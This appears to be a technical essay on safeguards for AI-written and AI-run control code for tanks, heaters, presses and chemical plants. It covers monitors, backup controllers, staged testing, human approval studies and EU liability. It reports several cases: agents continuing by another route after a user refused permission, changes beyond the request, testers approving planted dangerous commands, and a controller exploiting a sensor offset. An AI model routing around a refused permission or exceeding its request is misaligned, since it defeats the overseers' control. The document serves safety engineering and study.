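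The rule works only if *r* is the fastest possible rise. If somebody installs a pump with twice the flow and leaves the stop level at 1.75 m, the water has time to rise another 10 cm, which is enough to spill over the rim. The stop level for that pump should be 1.70 m. An engineer should also subtract the sensor's error. With the original pump, if the sensor can read 2 cm too low, the stop level should be 1.73 m instead of 1.75 m.

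### Simplex

Stopping the pump is enough if overflow is the only hazard. If the tank also supplies cooling water, something else has to run the pump properly after the monitor disconnects the AI. The Simplex architecture provides a simple, trusted controller for this.

The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose that a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has a proof. A small checker makes sure that the fast program only rearranges the items and that its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. The output is then always correct and usually fast. In control, as Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, observes, nobody may be able to tell whether a complicated controller's command is correct. It is enough to know that the plant will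 still be recoverable after the command. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) has this as a formula, which in simplified notation is

command to the plant = AI's command, if the predicted next state is in *S*; backup controller's command, otherwise

*S* must contain only states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. For the tank, these are the levels below 1.76 m, because the run-on takes up the last 4 cm. The level can rise by 1 cm before the next reading, so the AI keeps control below 1.75 m, as before. If an engineer set *S* to all levels below the rim, the monitor would let the pump run at 1.78 m. It would stop the pump at the next reading, but the tank would still overflow.

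For most plants, *S* is harder to write down. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how to calculate it as the plant runs. The monitor predicts the state the AI's command would produce, then simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in a region where the backup can hold it indefinitely.

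Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complicated, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which pilots had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

A backup is useful only if it runs in time and the complicated part can't damage it. On the tank, the AI's program and the backup should not share a microcontroller, since a crash would stop both. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) point out that in the classic design both the backup and the monitor have to be trustworthy. They propose a variant in which the backup sends sequences of commands in advance and the monitor stores a safe one. Then only the monitor has to be proved correct, and a model could write the backup as well.

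Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024*, a summary of the technical report TR 5469, lists related measures, including non-AI backups, limits on the AI's output, and voting among several AI models. Voting seems the weakest of these for language models, because they may all misread the same sentence.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that does nothing until 1.75 m and then takes over completely is crude. On a robot arm or a vehicle, it would cause repeated emergency stops. Control barrier functions generalize the tank's rule and can also slow the plant gradually.

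The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the tank, *h* = 1.76 − *L*, the distance in metres to the last level at which stopping still works. A command is permitted only if

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(current state), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1

If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. With *γ* = 1, the condition is only that the next *h* is not negative, which gives the stop level of 1.75 m again. With *γ* = 0.1, the remaining distance can shrink by at most a tenth in each second. Suppose that the pump has a variable speed and runs at a fraction *v* of full flow, so that the water rises by 0.01*v* metres a second. The condition becomes

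0.01*v* ≤ 0.1*h*, or *v* ≤ 10*h*

At 1.5 m, *h* is 0.26 and the pump can run at full speed. The limit starts to restrict the pump at 1.66 m, and at 1.71 m it allows at most half speed. For plants without fixed time steps, the condition is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a positive number. When the AI's command breaks the condition, the filter normally sends the closest permitted command instead.

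All of this relies on predicting what the plant will do. For the tank, the prediction takes one multiplication, but for a chemical reactor it may be harder to get right than the control code. If the prediction is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Learned controllers in industry

Industry has run AI controllers behind such limits for several years. These controllers are neural networks and similar programs trained on plant data or simulations, not language models, but the limits don't depend on how the controller computes its commands.

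*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early case, a cloud system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses settings for the cooling equipment. It discards any action that it has low confidence in or that breaks the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and the operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also kept the AI to a narrow range of operation, which reduced the energy savings. Cooling was 12 percent more efficient than before when the system started, and about 30 percent more efficient after nine months.

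It is less clear how widely Google uses the system today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says the company uses it across its data centres worldwide, but cites the 40 percent figure from 2016, when people still carried out the AI's recommendations by hand. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures are often not comparable and may not apply to other sites.

The fullest account is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes tests of a related system at two commercial sites by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane. The AI and Trane's ordinary rules controlled each site on alternate days for three months. The AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rules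 did. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions, which it could be sure of meeting, and 24 on later readings such as water temperatures, which it could only predict. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 possible actions, removed those that broke a limit, and chose among the rest. If none was left, or if a reading went too far over its limit, the ordinary rules took over. An operator had to switch on AI control at the start and again after any manual shutdown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

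The longest run is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial controls, trained an AI on a simulation of the column. For six months the AI only made recommendations, which operators entered by hand if they agreed, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI then ran the valves by itself for 35 days in early 2022.

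After almost a year of further operation, ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. In 2026 an ENEOS manager said that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The AI works within 5 percent of the target level, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

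Yokogawa paid for the 2026 coverage, and the other accounts come from Yokogawa and its customer. Four years of routine use is still good evidence that the arrangement works in one well-chosen place. It is weaker evidence that the limits work, because neither Yokogawa nor Google reports how often a limit overrode the AI. If that almost never happened, the good record is mostly due to the AI.

### Where the limits fail

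#### The monitor reads the same faulty sensor

A monitor that reads the tank's level sensor doesn't help if that sensor sticks at 0.5 m, because the reading stays below 1.75 m and the monitor lets the pump run. A float switch avoids this problem because it shares no parts with the sensor.

A milder version occurred in the cooling trials. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor in the shared pipe. The AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor showed 45 °F (about 7 °C), exactly the limit. This saved energy and broke no rule, as long as the main sensor was right. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm and no violation would have been recorded.

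#### Somebody drew the limit in the wrong place

If an installer mounts the level sensor 10 cm above the floor of the tank and nobody corrects for it, a reading of 1.75 m would mean a true level of 1.85 m. That is above the rim, so the monitor would never act. Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the limits. More often, they found limits that were too tight. Building managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Trane's ordinary rules also broke some limits, which suggests that the limits didn't describe how the buildings really worked.

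A limit that is too tight is easy to notice because the AI keeps running into it, but one that is too loose may go unnoticed until it is needed and fails. The only good check of a tank's fill limit is to fill the tank slowly, with somebody at the power switch, and see at what level the pump stops.

#### The harm lies inside the limits

Limits protect only against the harms that somebody listed. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter between a language model and an apparatus that traps charged atoms. The filter enforces limits such as a maximum radio-frequency power. The paper states that checking whether the experiment makes sense is outside the filter's scope.

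Penkov and colleagues report three errors that passed every check on their machine. The machine once ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten the glass and no sensor could detect that. A ruthenium layer that should have been 19.7 nanometres thick came out at about 13 because the deposition rate was based on much thinner layers. The layer spacing in the first two mirrors was about 20 percent too large, although the recipe had passed validation. Measurements of the finished mirrors revealed the spacing error, and the model used them to reduce it to 2.26 percent and then to 0.79 percent. These errors wasted some machine time. If a bad product could hurt somebody, the plant would need to inspect the product as well as limit the machine.

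#### The limit stops a healthy plant

An engineer who worries about a stuck sensor might limit the pump's running time. With the cooled machine switched off, the pump takes 130 seconds to raise the water from 0.2 m, where it starts, to 1.5 m, where it should stop, and 160 seconds to reach the rim. A limit of 140 seconds would therefore allow a full fill and prevent an overflow, but only while the machine is off. When the machine is drawing its 2 litres a second, filling the tank takes 217 seconds, so the limit stops the pump at about 1 m on every fill. If the pump then stays off until somebody resets it, the machine runs out of cooling water less than five minutes later.

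The operator will probably raise the limit to 230 seconds. That ends the false stops but removes the protection, because the tank overflows after 160 seconds when the machine is off. No single time limit suits both situations, so a float switch is the better choice. False stops can be rare, though. Penkov and colleagues cite a test in which the filter for the atom trap approved all 631 legitimate scripts it received, which is consistent with a false rejection rate of up to about one in 200.

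#### No output is safe to leave off

All the time limits so far switch something off, so someone has to decide what "off" means. The mirror machine's configuration didn't define a state to hold, so when a recipe paused after a fault, the machine didn't close any valves or stop any gas. An abort did shut everything down, but it took about 30 seconds, and the model received confirmation long before the machine was safe.

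Turning off a heating system in winter is hazardous. If a house is at 20 °C when it is −10 °C outside, and the difference halves every 28 hours without heat, the house will fall to 5 °C after 28 hours and to freezing point after about 44. A rule that turns the heater off whenever the AI stops responding is therefore harmless if the outage lasts an evening, but the pipes will burst if it lasts through a week's holiday.

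Insulin has the same difficulty, so the pump goes back to its programmed rate and not to zero. For the house, an electrician could wire a mechanical thermostat set to 8 °C in parallel with the AI's relay, so that either one can turn the heater on. A cut-out in series with both would switch the heater off if it overheated. The AI could then choose any temperature between the two limits, and if it crashed, the house would get cold but not freeze. Neither device helps if the heater breaks down, but the house cools slowly enough that a neighbour alerted by text message could bring an electric heater.

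## Testing, review and approval before code reaches the device

A frost thermostat keeps a house from freezing if the heater program is faulty, but the house still gets cold, so the owner would rather find the fault before installing the program. Engineers look for such faults in steps, starting on paper and ending on the running plant. The later steps are slower and riskier, but they can reveal undocumented facts about the plant.

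### From the request to full authority

Suppose that the tank's owner wants the control program to recognise a stuck level sensor. If the reading doesn't change for 10 seconds while the pump is running, the program should stop the pump. A language model writes the new version while the old one continues to run the plant. Seven steps take the new version from the request to unrestricted use:

| Step | What it can reveal on the tank | What can still get through |
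|---|---|---|
| Requirements and hazard review | Nobody has decided how the machine gets cooling water after the program stops the pump | Facts about the plant that nobody mentions |
| Static checks | The program declares a timer but never calls it, or the start button overrides the new stop | A stop level of 15 m, if no property contains the right number |
| Simulation | If the sensor sticks below 0.2 m, the program stops the pump and immediately starts it again | A wrong voltage conversion, because the simulator supplies the level in metres |
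| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The conversion assumes 3.3 V on a 5 V board, or the pump starts briefly at power-on | Differences between the simulated tank and the real one |
| Running alongside the old controller | The new program would stop the pump on a day when the sensor is healthy | The effects of the new program's own commands |
| Limited authority | The real pump runs on for 6 seconds, not 4 | Rare events |
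| Full authority with a way back | Faults that take months to appear | |

A compiler doesn't catch the unused timer. Kersting and colleagues used a static check for this kind of mistake to discard training examples that declared a function block without calling it.

CISA recommends much the same order for testing AI systems in industrial plants. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, with rough tests that are quick to repeat. They should then move to more realistic setups, including hardware in the loop, and only after that to the production system. In a hardware-in-the-loop test of the tank, the real controller runs the new program while a computer simulates the water, calculating its level and giving the controller the voltage that the sensor would produce. The tester can pull out a cable or cut the power at any point without spilling water.

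The new program can run alongside the old one, which engineers often call shadow mode. It receives the real readings and computes commands, but only the old program's commands reach the pump. A log records every disagreement. Suppose that on Fridays a cleaner takes 3 litres a second from the tank with a hose while the machine draws its usual 2. The inflow is also 5 litres a second, so the level stays constant even though the sensor is working. The new program would stop the pump after 10 seconds, and from a level of 1 m the tank would be empty about 100 seconds later. The simulation missed this because its builder didn't know about the hose. In shadow mode, the log records the disagreement on the first Friday, while the old program keeps the pump running and the machine supplied with cooling water.

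A trial from Monday to Thursday would have missed it too. The tank fills about 260 times in a working week of eight-hour days. If the two programs never disagree in that week, the rate of disagreement could still be as high as one in 87 fills (at 95 percent confidence), or three a week. Because the old program controls the plant, the readings also never show how the plant would have responded to the new one.

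Under limited authority, the new program runs the pump, but perhaps only in the daytime, with a technician at the power switch and the target water level lowered from 1.5 m to 1.0 m. If the program fails to stop the pump, the water takes 80 seconds to reach the rim instead of 30, and the technician has 76 seconds to act. ENEOS Materials introduced control of its distillation column in similar stages, starting with recommendations, then a short trial, then routine use.

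Once the new program has full authority, the owner keeps the old one ready and decides in advance when to return to it, for example if the water passes 1.6 m. CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Somebody should practise switching back, because the old program may not work if the technician has since replaced a sensor.

### Why a later edit cancels the evidence

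All this evidence concerns one version of the program on one plant. Two months later, the owner asks the model to add a counter for the pump's running hours. The model adds it and tidies up the program, moving the start-button line below the line that stops the pump. The earlier tests showed that the pump stopped with the button held down, but they were run on a program that no longer controls the tank.

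People make such edits too, but a technician usually changes only the necessary line, while a model may rewrite the whole file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% named changes beyond the request as a reason for intervening. An edit can also do harm without changing the pump's logic. If the hours counter writes to slow memory on every pass, the program reads the level less often.

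Industrial companies control changes to a plant or its program through a procedure called management of change, which requires a written reason, an assessment of what the change could affect, new tests and a named approver. With AI-written code, the test results must also be tied to the exact file tested. One way is to use a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anybody alters a single character. The test system stores the hash of the version that passed, and the installation tool accepts only a file with a matching hash.

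Static checks, simulations and many hardware-in-the-loop tests can run automatically, so it makes sense to repeat them all after every edit. A week in shadow mode is too long to repeat for each edit when an agent proposes ten a day, so the owner should collect the edits and release them together, perhaps once a month. An engineer may shorten the later steps only for a change that can't affect much. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to this, since swapping two lines was enough to disable the stop.

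Evidence that code is safe can also become outdated without anyone editing the code. A new pump with twice the flow makes the old stop level unsafe, and a supplier's update to a model that runs the plant live is in effect a new controller. CISA warns that changes in production can make an AI model less accurate, and recommends passing a model's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process.

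### Four levels of tool access

A coding agent with a USB cable can go from an idea to an installed program without asking anyone. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe a PLC programming assistant that prevents this by dividing its tools into four levels:

1. At the advisory level, the assistant answers in text and uses no tools.
2. At the code level, it writes a program in the chat window when the engineer asks for one.
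3. At the compilation level, the engineer starts the compiler, which returns any errors.
4. At the deployment level, the engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The paper demonstrates the assistant on a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. The assistant can search the plant's input and output list, variable names, modules and existing programs. When the engineer asks for blue discs, the assistant replies that the plant has no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them. But these records didn't describe the layout, so the researchers also had to explain where the magazines were and which way the conveyor ran, both of which an engineer could have seen by looking at the machine.

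In the published example, the engineer requests a sequence of five discs, compiles the program, asks for a change, compiles again and installs the result. During installation, the engineer chooses to delete the latches, values that a PLC keeps when the power goes off. Deleting them is probably harmless on a sorting machine, but on the tank it could erase the record that the level sensor is faulty.

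The four levels leave the decision to install with a person but give that person little evidence to base it on. In the example, the only test the model's code must pass before it runs the machine is compilation. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that showing whether a program works takes hardware-in-the-loop testing or expert review. They have tried the assistant on one plant and have not yet measured how well it performs. A disc in the wrong box does no harm, but a program for the tank should go through the simulation, the hardware test and the shadow run between levels 3 and 4. Even the advisory level carries some risk, because an engineer who asks for a boiler setpoint may type a wrong answer straight into the control panel.

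### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model can invent plausible but false answers that misinform operators.

Stopping the pump when the water reaches 1.7 m is clearly a safety decision, so a language model shouldn't make it while the plant runs. It is less clear whether a model may write the cut-off program beforehand. Invented answers are less of a worry there, because engineers can test the finished program before anything depends on it.

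"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, and they treat AI as another tool people make for that purpose. They want operators to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", partly because of delays. They also warn that when an AI controls equipment directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

The tank leaves 26 seconds for a stop command, so a person can approve a new program or setpoint but not every start and stop. Where an AI keeps updating the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. For instance, the AI could lower the tank's stop level on its own but need approval to raise it above 1.5 m.

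Any process that uses AI also needs a fallback to "traditional automation or manual" control. Operators should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. Manual control works as a fallback only if somebody still knows how to do it, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. They recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses, which on the tank could mean lifting the lid and looking inside.

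The guidance lists the detection of errors among the benefits of human oversight, but without figures. Measurements from software development are not encouraging.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on it. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with its coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

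An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both safeguards would still have let 110 dangerous commands through.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and would probably have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. That doesn't explain why they caught fewer commands as the session went on, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

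Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless and approving them is correct, so the high rate is only weak evidence that people approve without checking.

Users can't judge some approval requests from what they show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request itself was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever that file contains. A request to upload `firmware.bin` to a pump controller has the same defect, because the file name doesn't show that the pump's pin now works the other way round.

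Refusing a request may not stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. An agent denied permission to upload firmware over USB might try the device's wireless update instead.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully seem to approve other agent actions without close review about as often as other developers do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers reported that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved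 six of seven kinds of action without close review more often than the rest did. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages mean little, although people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness in a survey.

### Reviewing code over months

Reviewers usually have more time to read a program than to approve a command. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes to open-source software, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% between the first and last tenths of their reviews, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review over the same span.

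Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. The median size of the AI-written changes also stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains the pattern. However, they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, so the results could reflect either reviewer fatigue or a reasonable response to better code.

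The amount of code is a problem even for alert reviewers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

### Predicting what a home rule will do

Many smart homes run on short rules of the form "if something happens, while some condition holds, then do something." These rules are easy to read, but people can still misunderstand what they will do. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, identified errors in how people understand them. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 participants predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, and most classes of bug made correct predictions harder. People were therefore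 less reliable at judging the faulty rules that human approval is meant to catch.

A common mistake in reading rules is to confuse events with states. In many systems, the rule "if the level falls below 0.2 m, then start the pump" acts only when the reading crosses 0.2 m. If the power fails and returns when the level is already at 0.15 m, the system detects no crossing and the pump stays off. An owner who reads the rule as "whenever the level is below 0.2 m" would approve it, wrongly expecting the pump to start.

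Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched 30 people try to repair faulty rules in a simulated home. Ten of them worked on five tasks without help. Five of the ten fully repaired the rules in the easiest task, and at most two did in each of the other four. Participants misunderstood the "if", "while" or "then" part of a rule in 21 of these 50 sessions, and all 21 ended in failure.

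The other 20 people chose among repairs that a program had generated, and they usually did better. But they misread the rules far more often, for example by taking "above" for "below". Misreadings occurred in 28 of 50 sessions with one version of the tool and 18 of 50 with the other, compared with 1 in 50 when people wrote their own repairs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people misread text more easily when they haven't written it themselves. The participants who chose among generated repairs also had more text to read, which may account for some of the difference. In 10 of their 100 sessions, the participant rejected every correct repair.

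### From office software to plants

None of these studies observed an engineer approving control code for a real plant, and the testers' results may be too pessimistic for that situation. A plant might install a new program a few times a year, so the engineer would not have to review dozens of requests in a morning. The engineer also has training that the people in the simulated home mostly lacked, and may be standing next to the machine when it starts.

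A plant is harder in other ways. A developer can often restore a deleted file from a backup, and many office mistakes show up as soon as the program runs, but the tank's program runs normally with its two lines swapped until somebody holds the button at the wrong moment. Operators who supervise a model live would also face frequent requests, as the testers did. The answers from developers on safety-critical systems give no reason to assume that high stakes alone will keep people attentive.

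The testers' catch rate is therefore a reasonable warning for an operator who approves two hundred setpoints a week, but a poor estimate of how often an engineer who approves two releases a year would catch a problem.

### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics can argue that human approval is worse than useless because it protects nobody while making the plant look supervised. The evidence largely supports them when requests arrive one after another. Adding people would help only slightly. If each person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, two people whose misses are independent would catch about 25%. Two colleagues under the same time pressure would catch fewer, because they would be more likely to miss the same commands.

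Asking users for fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But users may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Independent tests reduce the burden on the approver, as the automated check did. They must be based on something other than the model's own interpretation of the request, or they will repeat its misreadings, as the gripper's checks did. For the tank, an engineer could choose the test situations from the hazard analysis before the model writes any code. An automated check doesn't justify dropping approval altogether, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

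The approver can also review what the program does instead of its source text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, asked 107 people to choose the home-automation program that met a stated goal. Some saw the rules themselves, with or without the differing words highlighted. Others saw the situations in which the programs behaved differently, or general properties such as whether a door could ever be unlocked at night. The rules were good enough for short programs, but for long and complex ones, people who saw the differences in behaviour or the properties chose correctly significantly more often and took no longer.

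Showing behaviour doesn't help if nobody looks at it. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a display of what each repair would have done in the past, and people consulted it in only 9 of 100 sessions. That display covered every affected event and all potentially related devices, whereas the more successful one concentrated on differences. An approval sheet for the tank's new program should therefore be short:

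| Situation | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fill, machine off | Peak 1.55 m | Peak 1.55 m |
| Start button held down at 1.5 m | Peak 1.55 m | Peak 1.55 m |
| Level sensor sticks at 0.5 m during a fill | Float switch stops the pump, peak 1.74 m | Program stops the pump, peak 0.65 m |
| Power returns with the level at 0.15 m | Pump starts | Pump stays off, machine runs out of water after 38 s |

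The third row is the improvement the owner wanted. The fourth is a fault, because the new version starts the pump only when the level crosses 0.2 m. Somebody who knows what the machine needs can see this without reading any code. The sheet covers only situations somebody thought of, so it would not include the Friday hose until the shadow run.

Owners can also measure whether approval works. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals from one person. A plant could go further by using the method of Anthropic's experiment. A few times a year, it would send the approver a version with a planted fault, which the installation tool would refuse even if the approver accepted it. If the approver accepts it, the plant should not count approval as a protection in its hazard analysis. The usual one-in-ten failure rate for a trained operator's response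 to an alarm looks optimistic for approval, because the testers missed the dangerous command more than eight times in ten, although their task was different.

### Oversight to match the consequence

How much testing, review and approval a device's code needs depends on how bad the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person or another system would catch the error in time. For a porch lamp, a careful review would be more trouble than the worst likely mistake, so an AI agent may install and revise the program by itself. The same lamp in a darkroom needs at least a test and an approval, because turning it on at the wrong moment could permanently ruin film.

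A home heater can start a fire or let the pipes freeze. If an overheating cut-out and a frost thermostat work independently of the program, the main harm left is discomfort, which the owner will notice. A model can then adjust the setpoint within a fixed range without approval for each change.

The tank above the electrical cabinet overflows too quickly for an approver to intervene, so the float switch has to provide the protection. The approver decides only whether to release a new program.

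An industrial press can close in a fraction of a second and permanently injure a hand. A wired interlock on the guard must keep the press from moving while the guard is open, whatever the control program does. A model may write the ordinary program that feeds and counts parts, but it should never control the press in real time, and nobody should be within reach of the press during the program's first runs.

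The table is the author's synthesis, and no standard prescribes it:

| | Porch lamp | Home heater | Tank above a cabinet | Industrial press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | Wasted electricity | Fire, burst pipes | Electric shock, ruined equipment | Permanent injury |
| Protection outside the AI's code | None needed | Overheating cut-out and frost thermostat | Float switch, tested regularly | Wired guard interlock, built and assessed as a safety function |
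| Tests before full authority | Switch it on and off once | Simulation with lost readings, then a bench test with a lamp in place of the heater | All seven steps | All seven steps, with nobody within reach at first |
| Human approval | None | Owner approves a short list of behaviours | Engineer who knows the plant approves the behaviour sheet | Qualified engineer approves the release after an independent assessment |
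| Live control by a language model | Acceptable | Setpoint only, within a fixed range | Setpoint only, with a fast program running the pump | No |
| After a later AI edit | Try it again | Repeat the simulation, and the bench test if inputs or outputs changed | Repeat all automatic tests, then a shadow run for each batch of edits | Repeat all seven steps and check the interlock |

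## Who is legally responsible for a changed control program

An owner who uses an AI to edit an industrial press's program may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. In the European Union, this depends mainly on two new laws: a product liability directive, which covers products sold or first used after 8 December 2026, and a machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under both, a change to a program has the same legal effect whether a person or an AI wrote it.

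### A press that stops too late

Suppose that a company in Germany bought a mechanical press in 2019. A light curtain 60 cm in front of the tool stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. The press takes 0.35 seconds to stop, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres a second covers

1.6 m/s × 0.35 s = 0.56 m

in that time, so the press is at rest before the hand arrives. In March 2027 the owner asks a coding agent to raise the output. The new program runs the press faster, and it now takes 0.45 seconds to stop. The hand covers 72 cm, which is 12 cm more than the distance to the tool. A worker reaches in for a stuck part and loses two fingers.

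The agent did not change the light curtain, which worked as designed. The program did what the owner asked for, but nobody measured the new stopping time.

### When the owner becomes the manufacturer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, explains that it takes effect without national legislation. An older directive still applies until 19 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

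Under Article 18 of the regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The modification can be physical or digital, and it has to meet three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either a new guard or protective device that requires a change to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for its stability or strength.

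The faster program increases an existing risk, and the manufacturer did not foresee it unless the press's documentation allows that speed. The third condition depends on how the owner addresses the risk. If the owner can move the light curtain back to 75 cm, the press needs no new device, and the change is probably not substantial. If a conveyor is in the way and the press needs an additional gate connected to its safety controller, the change is substantial. The same program could therefore make one owner a manufacturer but not another, depending on the space in front of the press.

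An owner who has made a substantial modification must check the press against the regulation's safety requirements, prepare technical documentation, declare "on its sole responsibility" that the press complies, and attach the CE mark. The owner must keep the documents available for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. Hand-fed presses for cold metalworking are on the regulation's list of riskier machinery. For these presses, manufacturers may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an independent body must take part.

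Even if the change is not substantial, the owner still has duties as an employer. Under EU rules on work equipment, employers must have a competent person inspect a machine after modifications that could make it unsafe. The owner therefore had to have the press inspected either way, and measuring its stopping time would have revealed the danger.

The regulation also treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and someone sells or supplies it separately from the machine. The owner's new program is not a safety component, because it only runs the press. A company that sold an AI-written program for stopping presses would have its own duties as the manufacturer of a safety component.

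Stricter rules apply to safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning machine learning that can change how the function behaves. A fixed program is not self-evolving, even if a language model wrote it. An independent body must always take part in assessing self-evolving safety functions. The regulation's annex on safety requirements also forbids control systems with such behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

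### Who pays for the injury

In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays first for the worker's treatment and any pension, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker normally can't sue the employer. The insurer can recover its costs from a grossly negligent employer, which might include one who installed the program without testing it.

A visiting customer who reached into the press would usually have no such insurance and could sue the owner. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. It counts software as a product. It also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. For a press, the Machinery Regulation defines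 what counts as substantial, so the position of the light curtain matters here too.

The press itself dates from 2019. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that older products stay under the old liability rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A software change can do this. According to the explanatory recitals in the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied or put into service when the change is made.

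#### What the customer has to prove

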